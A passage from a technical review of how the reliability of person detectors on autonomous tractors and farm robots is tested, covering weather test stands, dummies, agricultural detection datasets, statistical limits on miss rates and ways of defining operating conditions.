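The team sorts every measurement by rain, visibility, wind, brightness and humidity. It can then overlay a sensor's measured areas from different weather to find the common area, where the sensor detected the dummy in every kind of weather. A machine manufacturer can rely on this common area or set operating limits that exclude the weather that shrinks it most. However, the scheme has 7 classes for rain, 8 for visibility, 13 for wind, 5 for brightness and 3 for humidity, which makes 10,920 combinations. 6,000 measurements are too few to cover them all, although many of the combinations rarely occur.

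The stand can test areas up to 5.75 m long. That is enough for the feed mixer, which would need to detect a person about 2.1 m away if it had the example tractor's brakes and reaction time. The tractor needs 7.8 m on dry ground, so the stand is too short to test a detector for it.

### Reaction time, fog and gaps

Most of the published results come from one system, a lidar that scans a single plane. It uses conventional processing to report any object in its area and does not identify which objects are people. The results are therefore evidence of how weather affects a sensor, but provide little evidence of how it affects a learned detector.

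In the same weather, the lidar's measured area matched the set area better with a reaction time of 80 ms than with 320 ms. Some difference is expected, because the dummy moves 18 cm into the area in 80 ms and 74 cm in 320 ms. On the example tractor, the slower setting would add 1.2 m to the distance at which a person has to be in view. But a slower setting can let a lidar confirm an object over several scans, which helps it filter out raindrops. A comparison in one kind of weather is not enough to tell which setting is better overall.

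In fog with visibility under 200 m, the measured area was much larger than the set area, whereas without fog the two matched well. The lidar was reporting disturbances from the fog as well as the dummy, so a positive signal with the dummy in the area doesn't prove that the lidar detected it. The fog alone might have triggered the signal. A lidar that fog triggered constantly would never miss a person, but it would also keep the machine from moving. Meltebrink and colleagues propose comparing the position that a system reports with the dummy's true position. For systems that report a position, this would distinguish detections of the dummy from signals caused by fog.

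Another run took place on a dry, windless night with 94% humidity and a visibility of 888 m. The measured area was much smaller than the set area and contained a gap where the lidar did not detect the dummy, although it detected it all around the gap. Under the method, such a run counts as faulty. Under the 2021 design, a gap or a false detection means that the system is unsafe in that kind of weather, and the manufacturer has to exclude such weather or add another sensor. The article's percentages for this run do not fit its own formulas, because the shares of positions inside the set area with and without a detection should add up to 100% but add up to 103.9%.

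A histogram of 141 measurements with the same settings shows how much the measured area varied. The set area was within one standard deviation of the average, and the area from the night run was outside that range. The range is convenient for finding unusual runs, but it is a poor measure of safety. If the areas follow a normal distribution, about a third of them will fall outside it even when nothing is wrong. A lidar that misses the same corner every time would also produce very consistent measurements.

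In the article's one camera result, a radar and a stereo camera each had a measured area of 20 m², but the camera's area was in one piece and the radar's was in fragments. The team expresses this difference as compactness, which is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, and equals 1 for a circle. The camera scored 0.82 and the radar 0.16. This single pair of measurements does not show that stereo cameras are generally better.

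Christian Meltebrink, who developed the stand, has since completed a doctorate on it. The German science news service idw reported that the stand had moved to the university's campus, where researchers were evaluating the data and testing more sensors. The project's articles from 2021 and 2022 give no miss rate for any of the 15 systems and no results for a learned detector. The method could test such a detector without modification because it needs only a yes-or-no signal.

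### What 6,000 measurements could prove

Suppose one of the systems had completed 6,000 independent measurements without a miss. By the 3/n rule, its miss probability would be at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,000, at 95% confidence. With one encounter per 100 hours, this limit corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁶ missed detections per hour, which is within level b. Demonstrating the example tractor's target of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 measurements without a miss, or 1,250 days at the stand's pace.

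However, the 24 measurements made on one day share much of the weather, so they are not independent. If their correlation is 0.05, as assumed earlier for encounters on the same day, the 6,000 measurements are equivalent to about 2,800 independent ones, which rule out miss probabilities above 1 in 930.

All the measurements come from one site and one dummy. With the same-site correlation of 0.01 used earlier, 6,000 of them are equivalent to only 98 independent measurements, which rule out miss probabilities above 1 in 33.

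The count also restarts whenever the settings change. If all 141 measurements in the histogram had been free of misses, they would rule out miss probabilities above 1 in 47 for that version of the lidar.

### Turning the areas into a score

*Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (Komesker, Meltebrink and colleagues, 2024) turns the measured areas into scores that a machine manufacturer can compare. The reliability score is the percentage of recorded positions inside the expected area at which the system reports the dummy. The availability score is the percentage of positions outside that area at which the system correctly reports nothing. The paper presents the scores as compatible with IEC TS 62998, a specification for safety-related sensors.

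Before calculating the scores, they correct the set area for the system's delay. The dummy will be some way inside the area before any system can report it, so they move the edge inwards by the relative speed multiplied by the delay. They also ignore positions close to the new edge, where small errors in the test could decide the result. The delay correction is fair when comparing how well sensors cope with weather, but it means that a slow system can get a perfect score. In their example, a machine travelling at 25 km/h covers 6.94 m while a sensor takes one second to classify an object. A manufacturer that uses the score has to add this distance back when calculating how far ahead the machine must detect people.

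Komesker and colleagues suggest that standards could require a reliability score above a threshold for PL c, with 90% as an illustration. The score counts recorded positions, and one crossing of the area produces many of them, so a system that reports everyone slightly late and a system that completely overlooks 1 person in 10 can both score 90%. Counting encounters instead would distinguish the two. With one encounter per 100 hours, the second system would have 10⁻³ missed detections per hour, more than 300 times the upper limit for PL c.

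The scores in the article are also illustrative. Five of its six authors worked for the sensor manufacturer SICK. Komesker and Meltebrink (2025), in Geimer's *MOBILE MACHINES*, accept that the scores will be useful only once standards specify the required values and a common way to measure weather. They add that nobody has yet built a test environment that applies the method to a whole machine.

### Does a dummy stand for a person?

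The Agro-Safety dummy models an upright child, which is only one of the cases that KAN wants dummies to cover. If 1 in 20 people in a tractor's path are kneeling or lying down, tests with upright dummies alone cannot show that the overall miss rate is below 1 in 20.

For a lidar or radar, testers can at least check the dummy against a short list of physical properties. Future Farming's *How safe are autonomous agricultural machines?* describes a team that started with a simple mannequin, which had human proportions but did not reflect light as human skin does. For the later dummy, the team measured how strongly its black cotton reflects light and planned to repeat the measurement as the cloth aged outdoors. The dummy reflected less radar than a 28-year-old man, as expected from a smaller body, and clothing made almost no difference.

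No list exists of the features a test dummy must share with a person to be a fair test of a learned detector. A network trained on photographs of people may rely on faces, hair, bare arms or the way clothes fold. A dummy in black cotton lacks most of these, so the network could miss it more often than it would a child. The dummy can also be easier to detect than a child, because a dummy on a frame is never half hidden by leaves, and if images of it get into the training data, the network may learn to recognise that particular dummy. Testers can check for such differences by placing real people and dummies in the same positions in front of a parked machine and comparing the detector's confidence scores.

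ARRNet's live detection test suits such a comparison because it uses both. The people in ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) are adults in light, dark or high-visibility clothing, who may carry a tray or a box. An observer notes whether the robot signals a detection with a light or a sound. The robot does not have to indicate where the person is, so a false detection at the right moment could count as a success, as with the lidar in fog.

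### Five repeats and a 95% pass mark

ARRNet arranges its tests in order of risk. A robot must pass a test on recorded data and then the live detection test before it takes the stopping test. In the stopping test, it drives towards a dummy, a trolley or a cardboard box on a path 10 to 20 m long. The obstacle is either there from the start or enters the path five seconds before the robot arrives. At 1 m/s, that leaves the robot 5 m to detect it and stop.

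ARRNet asks for at least five repeats of each trial and a detection rate of at least 95%. In a set of five, a single miss lowers the rate to 80%, so the robot has to detect the obstacle every time to pass. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 10 will pass a set of five trials 59% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true detection rate is at least 95%, testers would need 59 trials without a miss. Even then, the detector might miss 1 person in 20, a rate 500 times the example tractor's target.

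The pass mark is more reasonable for the small robots it is meant for, some of which may be too light and slow to cause serious injury. For a tractor, passing would show little more than that the detector, controller and brakes work together. The procedure is still useful because it records the detection and stopping distances, which testers can use to recalculate the result for a faster machine or a slippery surface.

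### Recording the same field through the seasons

AI-TEST-FIELD, another project with researchers from Osnabrück, is better suited to learned detectors. In *AI-TEST-FIELD*, Krause, Martinez and colleagues (2023) describe a 100 m L-shaped rail on which a carrier moves cameras and lidars past three areas, such as row crops, grassland and fallow. Two pedestrian dummies stand at surveyed positions up to 30 m away. Because the positions of the carrier and the dummies are known, the system can label the recordings automatically. In a second paper with the same main title, Krause, Iqbal and colleagues (2023) add that the field can represent conditions after tillage, mowing and harvest.

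The 30 m range is more than the example tractor needs, even on wet soil. The project also keeps the raw sensor data, so developers can test a retrained network on the same scenes. Because the carrier repeats the same route, they can see how the detector's confidence in one dummy at one distance changes as the crop grows. This would show whether the maize or a different camera angle caused a miss in July.

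Joachim Hertzberg, one of the researchers, told the German agrochemical association IVA (2024) that the project is working on datasets that cover all the environmental conditions that occur in the field. One site can cover only some of them. A thousand passes in front of two dummies also show only the same two figures, so the data capture much more of the variation in weather and crops than in people.

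Barrelmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing*, point out further limits of testing on a rail. The carrier does not shake like a tractor on rough ground, raises no dust, and has no cultivator to block the sensor's view. A detector that works on the rail could still fail on the machine.

### Taking the test to other farms

Barrelmeyer and colleagues built equipment that testers can take to any field. Three battery-powered stations stand around the field, each with a lidar that scans in all directions and a satellite receiver that provides the station's position and the exact time. A computer later combines the scans into one three-dimensional picture, up to 20 times a second. It removes the ground and everything that appears in an earlier scan of the empty field, then draws a box around what remains. The robot under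 test needs no extra equipment and sends no data, so testers can judge a manufacturer's finished machine without access to its software.

In the first trial, the stations tracked a 5.5 m long robot across 26,291 m² of harvested maize field. The robot drove at up to 20 km/h, slightly faster than the example tractor. The stations detected it even in the corners of the field, up to 120 m from the nearest station, where about 80 lidar points fell on it and the program needs at least 25 to recognise an object.

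The team has not yet tested the system with people. The robot's frontal area is about ten times that of a standing adult, so an adult in a far corner would return about 8 points, well below the minimum, and a kneeling adult would return even fewer. Testers would have to watch a smaller field or add stations. They would also need to test the system in a standing crop, because maize that hides a worker from the tractor may also hide the worker from the stations. The stations would then have no record of the worker, and testers would not count the tractor's failure to detect them.

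If the team solves these problems, the stations could help with the weakest point of the other trials, their use of a single site each. Testers could spread their encounters over many farms and measure where the person was and where the machine stopped in each encounter.

### Natural weather and fog chambers

Researchers can also simulate weather in a chamber with fog machines or sprinklers. Meltebrink and colleagues object that chamber tests usually cover one condition at a time, while outdoor fog may come with darkness, damp clothing and a wet lens. Such combinations can matter because a detector may detect people in daytime fog and on clear nights but miss them in fog at night.

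Testers who rely on natural weather have to wait for it. If dense fog occurs 1% of the time, the stand's 2,000 scheduled runs would include about 20 in fog. Twenty runs without a miss rule out only miss probabilities above 1 in 7. Fog also triggers additional runs, which help, but these too depend on fog occurring. The 2021 article therefore suggests putting the stand in a chamber to test in weather that is rare outdoors.

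In a chamber, testers can also thicken the fog step by step until the sensor no longer detects the dummy. Komesker and colleagues mention a measure based on this kind of test, the minimum object-detectable transmittance, which is the smallest share of light that must pass through the fog for the sensor to detect an object. The French research institute INRAE has developed a procedure for testing how whole robots detect obstacles in rain and fog. According to Barrelmeyer and colleagues, ISO 18497-4, a 2024 standard on verifying the safety of automated farm machines, lists this procedure as an example.

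An outdoor stand, unlike a chamber, can record how often each kind of weather occurs. Only the scheduled runs are suitable for this, because the triggered runs over-represent rain and fog. The scheduled runs also include night tests, which fall outside the example tractor's daylight-only operational profile, so the manufacturer would have to discard those before using the rest to weight its miss rates.

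Fog-chamber results are easier to apply to a lidar than to a learned detector. Whether a lidar pulse returns from a person depends mainly on the distance, the fog and the clothing, which testers can reproduce indoors. A learned detector also responds to the background, such as a field of maize, which the chamber doesn't reproduce. Before relying on a miss rate measured in a chamber, a manufacturer should use it to predict how often the detector will miss a dummy in natural fog, and then test that prediction in the field.

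## Experiments with learned detectors in new places, seasons and soils

The Agro-Safety trials mostly measured equipment that reports any object in its way. A learned detector can also fail because a field looks different from its training images. Researchers measure this effect by training the detector in one set of conditions and testing it in another. Early experiments on farms used methods developed for city streets. *People in the weeds* (2015) applied three urban pedestrian-detection algorithms to an autonomous tractor's images, where weeds and branches often hid people.

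### Person detection in two orchards

*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) later presented a much larger comparison and introduced the NREC Agricultural Person-Detection Dataset, named after Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. Between 2013 and 2015, the team filmed from a tractor in a Florida orange grove and from a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard. The dataset has about 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 images without people. Eleven people stood, crouched and walked in front of the vehicles, and the team used a mannequin for falls and for lying on the ground.

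The team compared its own network, MFC, with two leaders on street benchmarks, RPN+BF and MS-CNN, and a widely used general design, DetectNet. MFC also processes a wide area around each candidate, because shadows and the ground help it recognise a small, distant figure. The team trained all four on orchard images, so the comparison shows how well street designs adapt to orchards. This is an easier test than using a street-trained detector there unchanged.

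The score is the detection rate averaged over several requirements for how much the detector's box must overlap the labelled box, and over thresholds that allowed between one false detection in 10 images and one in 1,000. Even the strictest threshold would produce about 27 false detections an hour at the camera's 7.5 images per second. A tractor that stopped for each of them would be idle for about ten minutes in every hour of driving, so the detection rate for people at a usable threshold would probably be lower than these scores.

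| Test images of people | RPN+BF | MS-CNN | DetectNet | MFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70% visible | 52.1% | 60.7% | 10.5% | 67.3% |
| 30 to 70% visible | 31.8% | 40.9% | 6.1% | 47.2% |
| Less than 30% visible | 9.9% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| Typical postures | 48.8% | 59.5% | 10.2% | 62.7% |
| Falling, lying or on a ladder | 14.0% | 19.1% | 0.7% | 41.1% |
| Large in the image (mostly nearer than 10 m) | 59.7% | 72.7% | 17.3% | 69.0% |
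| Medium (mostly 10 to 20 m) | 67.7% | 59.5% | 4.4% | 70.7% |
| Small (mostly beyond 20 m) | 15.7% | 30.3% | 1.7% | 47.6% |

The best detector for a tractor depends on how far away it has to detect people. MS-CNN scores best on people who appear large in the image. But the example tractor must detect a person at least 11.1 m away on wet soil, and MFC does better beyond 10 m.

Unusual postures lower every detector's score, and someone who has fallen is also the least able to get out of the way. Moving people were easier to detect than people who stayed in place (70.4% against 56.4% for MFC). This may be because the moving people were less often hidden or far away, rather than because they were moving, since none of the detectors used movement.

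These scores are per image, so they do not show how often a detector would miss a person throughout an encounter. MFC's overall score, excluding the most heavily hidden people, was 59.4%. If a detector found a person in 59% of images, independently each time, it would miss the person in all 44 sets of images before the 7.8 m mark in only about one in 10¹⁷ encounters. If the same weeds hid the person in every image, it could miss the person in 41% of encounters. The actual rate could be anywhere between these extremes.

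Pezzementi and colleagues also trained MFC on different sets of images to test how well it carries over from one orchard to the other.

| Training images | Score in oranges | Score in apples | Score for unusual postures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges only | 52.0% | 43.4% | 13.0% |
| Apples only | 41.9% | 61.1% | 37.6% |
| Both | 59.1% | 65.8% | 41.1% |
| Both, plus city streets | 56.5% | 62.9% | 38.1% |

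A detector trained only in the other orchard scored 10 points lower in the orange grove and 18 points lower in the apple orchard than one trained in the orchard where it was tested. The crop is only one possible reason, because the orange grove also had thicker foliage, taller weeds and flatter ground, and the team used a different vehicle there.

The scores for unusual postures suggest that the mix of training images also matters. These postures made up about a sixth of the apple images but only a seventeenth of the orange images, and the detector trained on the apple images was almost three times as good at finding people in such postures. A manufacturer could stage more of them in any orchard, without waiting for another season.

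A detector's low score in a new place is also hard to interpret without its score in the place where it was trained. *The MONET dataset* (2023) contains thermal drone images of people at two rural sites, a dirt road and a runway. In its example images from the dirt road, even detectors trained on that road missed some people.

### Open fields, woods and building sites

Orchard rows limit where people can appear. In *OPEDD*, Neigel, Ameli and colleagues filmed people outside orchards, in meadows, woods, farmland, paddocks and construction sites. Their 1,018 images show 2,801 people, some of them crouching, lying down or doing handstands. A network trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, had an average precision of 0.68, which rose to 0.80 after further training on OPEDD images. Average precision combines the share of detections that are real people with the share of real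 people detected, and a perfect score is 1.

That gain shows that local images help, but the published scores combine all five settings, so they do not show whether a network trained in meadows would work on a construction site.

*A Novel Dataset for Evaluating and Alleviating Domain Shift for Human Detection* (Nousi, Mpampis and colleagues, 2022) gives separate figures for missed people and false detections. The researchers labelled 805 wide-angle images from Robotti, a Danish field robot, and 158 of these contained people. A detector trained on COCO found 55.4% of the people. After the researchers retrained it on a mixture of COCO and field images, it found 70.1%, and the share of its detections that were correct rose from 70.1% to 93.9%.

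The labelled images all came from one collection, so the detector was retrained on backgrounds similar to those in the test images. It still missed three people in ten, counted per image.

Images without people take little work to prepare because nobody has to draw boxes on them. When Nousi and colleagues added only people-free field images to the COCO images, the share of correct detections rose to 79.4%, but the share of people found fell slightly, from 55.4% to 53.5%. They consider this good performance, but for a tractor it means fewer needless stops and no improvement in detecting people.

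This kind of training could also do harm. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes two training sets that share 510 street images with pedestrians. One adds 510 street images without people, and the other adds 510 kiwifruit orchard images without people. Because people appear only in the street images of the second set, a network could do well in training by learning that orchards never contain people.

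*FieldSAFE* (Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues, 2017) covers more kinds of sensor than the other datasets. A tractor carried ordinary, stereo and thermal cameras, a lidar and a radar while mowing a 3.3-hectare Danish field. Four people walked, sat and lay in its path, and adult and child mannequins stood elsewhere in the field. A drone hovering at 75 m recorded the people's positions, so researchers can compare several sensors in the same encounter.

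FieldSAFE's two hours of recordings all come from 25 October 2016, so the dataset alone cannot show the effect of season. Users also have to allow for delays between the sensors. Images from the 360-degree camera arrived up to 4.5 seconds late, and a tractor moving at 5 m/s would travel 22.5 m in that time.

The scores on NREC and OPEDD come from detectors built in 2020 or earlier, and a current detector may do much better on the same images. However, Frontiers Journals' *How can smart agricultural equipment accurately detect pedestrians in complex scenarios?* (2025) still lists variable lighting and frequent occlusion as reasons why existing algorithms are not accurate enough on farmland.

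A common benchmark would make progress easier to measure. The *Agri-Human Dataset Benchmark*, from the LCAS robotics group in Lincoln, England, provides programs for training a detector on one collection of images and testing it on another. The collections include FieldSAFE, street scenes and COCO. The benchmark can also test a pretrained detector without further training, which a manufacturer needs to do before relying on a general-purpose model.

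### Crops, growth stages and soils

Researchers who work on crops, weeds and terrain have more reason to vary season and soil, because their detectors have to recognise the plants and the ground. These tasks are not safety functions. A missed weed reduces yield somewhat, and a misjudged headland (the strip where the tractor turns) may damage a few plants.

Experiments with weed detectors can show that a change in the field affects a learned detector, but not how many people a person detector would miss. A weed changes shape as it grows, while a person looks much the same in April and July apart from clothing. The season matters to a person detector mainly because it changes the background and how much of the person is visible. A weed detector could therefore fail in July when a person detector still works. Good results on weeds do not show that a person detector is reliable either, because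 a weed detector does not have to recognise a worker partly hidden by leaves.

The review *Deep learning–based approaches for weed detection in crops* describes deep-learning models as strongly robust to changes in light, weed density and background. Claims in individual studies can be more cautious. *Computer vision-based steering path visualization of headlands in soybean fields* reports that its detector found 92.7% of headlands and that 94.1% of its detections were correct, but these figures cover only a limited range of growth stages in young soybeans. The study lists backlighting, dense weeds and varying soil moisture among the conditions it did not test thoroughly.

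The same study measured distance errors of up to 6% at 7 to 10 m. If a person detector overestimated the distance to a worker 7.8 m away by 6%, the error would be 0.47 m. This is more than the 0.3 m clearance in the stopping calculation, so a tractor could brake too late even if it recognised the worker in time.

To isolate the effect of season or crop, researchers have to keep everything else as similar as possible. The vineyard lidar study *Low Cost, High Efficiency* did this for season by scanning the same vineyard in different months, so its results point to foliage as the cause. The effect may be larger or smaller for people in camera images.

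*Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* used a similar design for crops. It trained a rover's obstacle detector on 5,400 obstacle-free images of rapeseed at Pressac in France, then tested it on rapeseed and maize in the same area. The obstacles included tarpaulins, hoses and occasionally people. The rover and the area stayed the same, which removes much of the confounding found in the comparison between the two NREC orchards, but the two crops can still differ in soil and season.

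The 7,800 images in the maize test came from only 13 recordings. If the detector had worked perfectly in all 13, and the recordings were independent, this would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 5 recordings. An experiment can therefore isolate a crop's effect well but still be far too small to support a safety target.

Neither design isolates the effect of soil. Testers could do so by staging each encounter twice in the same place, once on dry ground and once after watering it, with the same dummy, posture and light. They would then count only the pairs in which the detector missed the dummy in exactly one of the two runs. If moisture made no difference, each miss would be equally likely on wet or dry ground, and the chance that all the misses in six such pairs fell on wet ground would be 1 in 64.

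But a good detector rarely misses. If it missed 1 dummy in 1,000 on wet soil, the crew would need about 6,000 pairs to see six misses. Comparing the confidence scores within each pair would reveal an effect with far fewer pairs, because every pair would then provide information.

### Rain, fog, dust and low sun

Many collections of off-road images contain some bad weather, but often not enough to measure its effect. Only 823 of the 11,479 images in *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) show rain. OPEDD includes people photographed against direct sunlight, but its published scores do not separate these images from the rest. The NREC team chose cameras that cope with strong sun and deep shadow, and recorded the weather for every video. The team did not split its results by weather, but anyone with the dataset could.

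None of these collections provides a miss rate for people in dust. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* compares the sensors in general terms, listing thermal cameras as robust against dust and lidar as sensitive to it. Engineers can use this comparison to choose a sensor, but not to calculate reliability.

Simulated weather lets researchers test a detector on the same image at many intensities. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, added fog, rain, snow and four kinds of difficult lighting to images. They increased each effect step by step until the detector first failed, then averaged these failure points over all the images. On a scale from 0 (the original image) to 100% (the strongest effect), the average was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage detector, and about 43% for two versions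 of YOLO, a faster type.

An average of this kind is useful for comparing detectors but unsafe as an operating limit. If a detector fails on nine images at 80% and on one at 5%, the average is 72.5%, yet the detector already misses the person in one image in ten at 5%, when the effect is barely noticeable. The manufacturer would have to base the limit on the images where detection fails first, convert the percentage into something a tractor can measure, such as visibility in metres, and check that real fog affects the detector in the same way.

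### A statistical test for changed conditions

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026), Patel and Jung tested whether a detector that meets a target in one condition also meets it in another. They used lidar recordings of cars from two public road datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Each detector combined four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The detector's uncertainty was high when the networks disagreed about a car's position or had low confidence that it was there.

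The target is to keep the share of accepted detections that are wrong at or below a limit such as 1%. This share is calculated for each lidar scan and then averaged over all scans. To meet the limit, the detector rejects every detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

They choose the threshold with the Learn then Test method. It tries thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, stops at the first one that fails a statistical test, and keeps the one before it. If the recordings are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as later use, the chosen threshold meets the limit with 95% probability.

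They then apply the same threshold to separate recordings from the new condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average share of wrong detections. The target holds in the new condition if the whole interval is at or below the limit, and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval extends from below the limit to above it, the data are inconclusive.

The experiments tested changes between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between the nuScenes and KITTI datasets, each with its own detector. When every scan was counted as independent, 168 of 240 cases led to a decision. At the 1% limit, moving a threshold from nuScenes to KITTI was the only change that made the target clearly fail in all five random divisions of the data. The target also failed in some divisions after a change of distance. Rain caused no clear failure at 1%, but it did at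 an exploratory limit of 10%.

Where the target held at 1%, the detector met it by rejecting most of the cars it had correctly detected. It would have passed at most 29% of them to the vehicle. Such a target does not penalize missed detections, so a person detector could meet it perfectly by never reporting anyone.

The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of uncertainty, did not reveal every problem. It ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) and shows how well the uncertainty value separates correct from wrong detections. All four changes in the table led to clear failures at one or more limits.

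| Change of condition | Area under the curve | Wrong detections before any rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

The measure improved slightly in rain, but a threshold chosen for the 10% limit let through 17% wrong detections, compared with 9% in clear weather. The rain recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the increase.

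Like images of the same field, successive scans of the same street are not independent. When each continuous recording was counted as one unit, only 5 of the 240 cases gave a decision, all of them at the 10% limit. For a 1% limit, the method needs at least 299 independent units to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it in a new condition. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. The study therefore gives good reasons to doubt that a target carries over to new conditions, but no firm estimate of how often it fails to do so.

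On a tractor, the main danger is a missed person. Patel and Jung recommend a second target for missed objects, which testers could check with the same kind of interval. To show that a limit of 1 miss in 10,000 also holds in dust, a crew would need at least 36,900 independent dusty encounters without a miss. This is more than the earlier figure of 30,000 because the test allows only a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the detector. At one encounter every five minutes, the test would take about 3,070 hours.

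Showing that a detector exceeds the limit can take far less testing. If a crew plans 2,400 independent dusty encounters and the detector misses two people, an exact binomial calculation rules out a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same 2.5% error level. A detector that misses 5 in 1,000 people in dust would miss 12 on average in such a test. Manufacturers can therefore find the worst conditions with fairly small tests and exclude them from the operating limits before paying for the longer test.

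Testers also have to define each condition narrowly, so that the dust or rain in the test resembles what the tractor later encounters in use. The "rain" label in nuScenes covers both falling rain and wet roads and doesn't specify how heavy the rain is.

### More data and larger models

The experiments partly support the view that these results come from training detectors on too little data, and that larger models trained on more varied images will remove the problem. Training on both NREC orchards gave better results in each orchard than training on that orchard alone. Nousi and colleagues found that, for the same detector design, training on COCO instead of the smaller VOC collection raised the share of correct detections in the field images from 42.2% to 70.1%.

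However, more training images do not always improve a detector. Adding images of city streets to the NREC training data lowered the scores in both orchards, although adding orchard images improved detection in streets. Pettersen and Zhu found that training on simulated bad weather made detectors more robust at first, but too much could make them less robust again. A manufacturer that retrains its detector for dust therefore has to repeat the tests in clear air.

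These results already include detectors pretrained on large general image collections. MFC started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The detectors tested on OPEDD and Robotti images started from COCO, and further training on local images still clearly improved them in both cases. Newer models have learned from far more images and may need less local training or none. But NREC and OPEDD have been public for years, so their images may be in a new model's training data. Fresh recordings from a farm that has never published any would be a fairer test.

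Larger models also need more computing power. On a small onboard computer, YOLOv3, the most accurate detector overall in Nousi and colleagues' comparison, processed 15 images per second, and the fastest detector processed 35. The example tractor produces 60 stereo pairs a second, so running YOLOv3 on just one image from each pair would take four such computers. If a larger model took an extra second to respond, the tractor would have to detect people 5 m farther away.

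A large model may be more useful away from the tractor, where it does not have to run in real time. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* labelled its test images with the help of SAM2, a large pretrained model that outlines objects in pictures and video. This makes bigger tests practical. But if the labelling model misses the same half-hidden child as the detector and nobody checks the image, the test will not count the detector's error.

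Average accuracy can also improve a lot with little effect on misses in rare situations. Suppose a detector encounters 10,000 people, 100 of them half hidden by the crop. It misses 50 of these 100 and 100 of the other 9,900, so it finds 98.5% overall. If more training data removed every miss among the clearly visible people, it would find 99.5%, but it would still miss 50 people in 10,000, which is 50 times the target.

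Tests on the existing datasets could not confirm that even a perfect detector meets the target. The table overstates what such tests could show, because it includes the training data and counts each recording as one independent encounter, or each image where the number of recordings is unknown.

| Dataset | Units counted | Miss rates that a perfect score would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| NREC | 455 videos | Above 1 in 150 |
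| OPEDD | 1,004 videos | Above 1 in 335 |
| Robotti images | 158 images with people | Above 1 in 53 |

A larger model may well miss fewer people than any detector tested so far. The manufacturer would still need the same 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, because that number does not depend on the model's size.

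## Operating limits, run-time monitors and second sensors

A manufacturer that cannot stage tens of thousands of encounters in dust can keep its tractor out of dust. If the tractor works only in conditions like those of the test, its measured miss rate still applies. But someone has to write those conditions down, and the tractor has to detect when it has left them.

### Limits for a combine harvester

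Felske and colleagues' framework for farm machines sorts operating conditions into four groups: the farming process, the scenery (such as crop, soil and slope), the environment (weather, light and dust) and moving objects. The machine must not operate in any condition that isn't listed. A listed condition covers all its varieties unless a more detailed entry narrows it. An entry for "humans" therefore includes toddlers and people lying down, and a manufacturer that lists "humans" has to test for them.

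The process group describes how the machine changes the field. In a wheat-harvesting example, the crop is 40 to 60 cm high before the combine passes and 5 to 25 cm afterwards, so the limits have to allow both ranges.

Engineers check draft limits against imagined situations. The first draft for the combine lets it work day and night except in heavy rain or dense fog, and allows people in the field only inside machines. In one situation, a walker with a dog crosses the field, and in another, spectators with umbrellas gather at the edge. Nobody can reliably keep such people out, so the second draft allows people on foot as well. In a third situation, a nearby tractor raises a dense cloud of dust, so the second draft excludes dust with visibility of 50 m or less. It also excludes fog and heavy rain with visibility of 25 m or less, and restricts the combine to winter wheat in Portugal.

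The example is deliberately simplified and does not describe a real machine, but it shows how easily a gap can remain after revision. One of the imagined situations includes glare from a low sun, but the second draft has no entry for glare, so it would still allow the combine to drive toward the sun.

A visibility limit is also hard to judge without knowing the machine's speed. Under the fog formula used earlier, a person 7.8 m away keeps 63% of their contrast at 50 m visibility and 39% at 25 m. Whether 39% is enough depends on the detector, so the manufacturer has to measure the miss rate near a proposed limit before adopting it. Felske and colleagues also recommend testing how the machine behaves beyond its limits.

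### Deriving limits from recorded conditions

Experts who write limits by hand tend to give each condition its own range, which can allow combinations that nobody has tested. For example, if a crew has tested a detector in fog by day and in clear air at night, fog at night is within both ranges.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the limits from records instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as visibility, rainfall and the height of the sun. The method puts a bell-shaped curve around every point. A new condition has an affinity to point i of

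αᵢ = exp(−d²/2)

where d is its distance from the point, in units of the curve's width. The method then combines the affinities to all N points:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

The new condition is within the limits if α reaches a threshold.

Suppose the records contain only two visibilities, 80 m and 100 m, and each curve is 10 m wide. A visibility of 90 m is one width from both points, so each affinity is 0.61 and the combined value is 0.85. A visibility of 60 m gives a combined value of 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the tractor may work at 90 m and has to stop at 60 m. Fog at night would also score low, because it is far from both the foggy days and the clear nights.

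Christensen and colleagues use held-out records to set the threshold so that the limits wrongly exclude only a chosen share of acceptable conditions. If a condition known to be unacceptable still scores too high, the method repeatedly shrinks whichever curve contributes most to its score until the score is low enough. They validated the method on artificial data and an aviation case.

A serious weakness of the method for tractors is that it does not account for how often a condition occurs in the records, so one encounter in dust widens the operating limits as much as a thousand would. A manufacturer would have to stage enough encounters in a condition to measure a miss rate before adding that condition to the records.

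### Which limits a tractor can check

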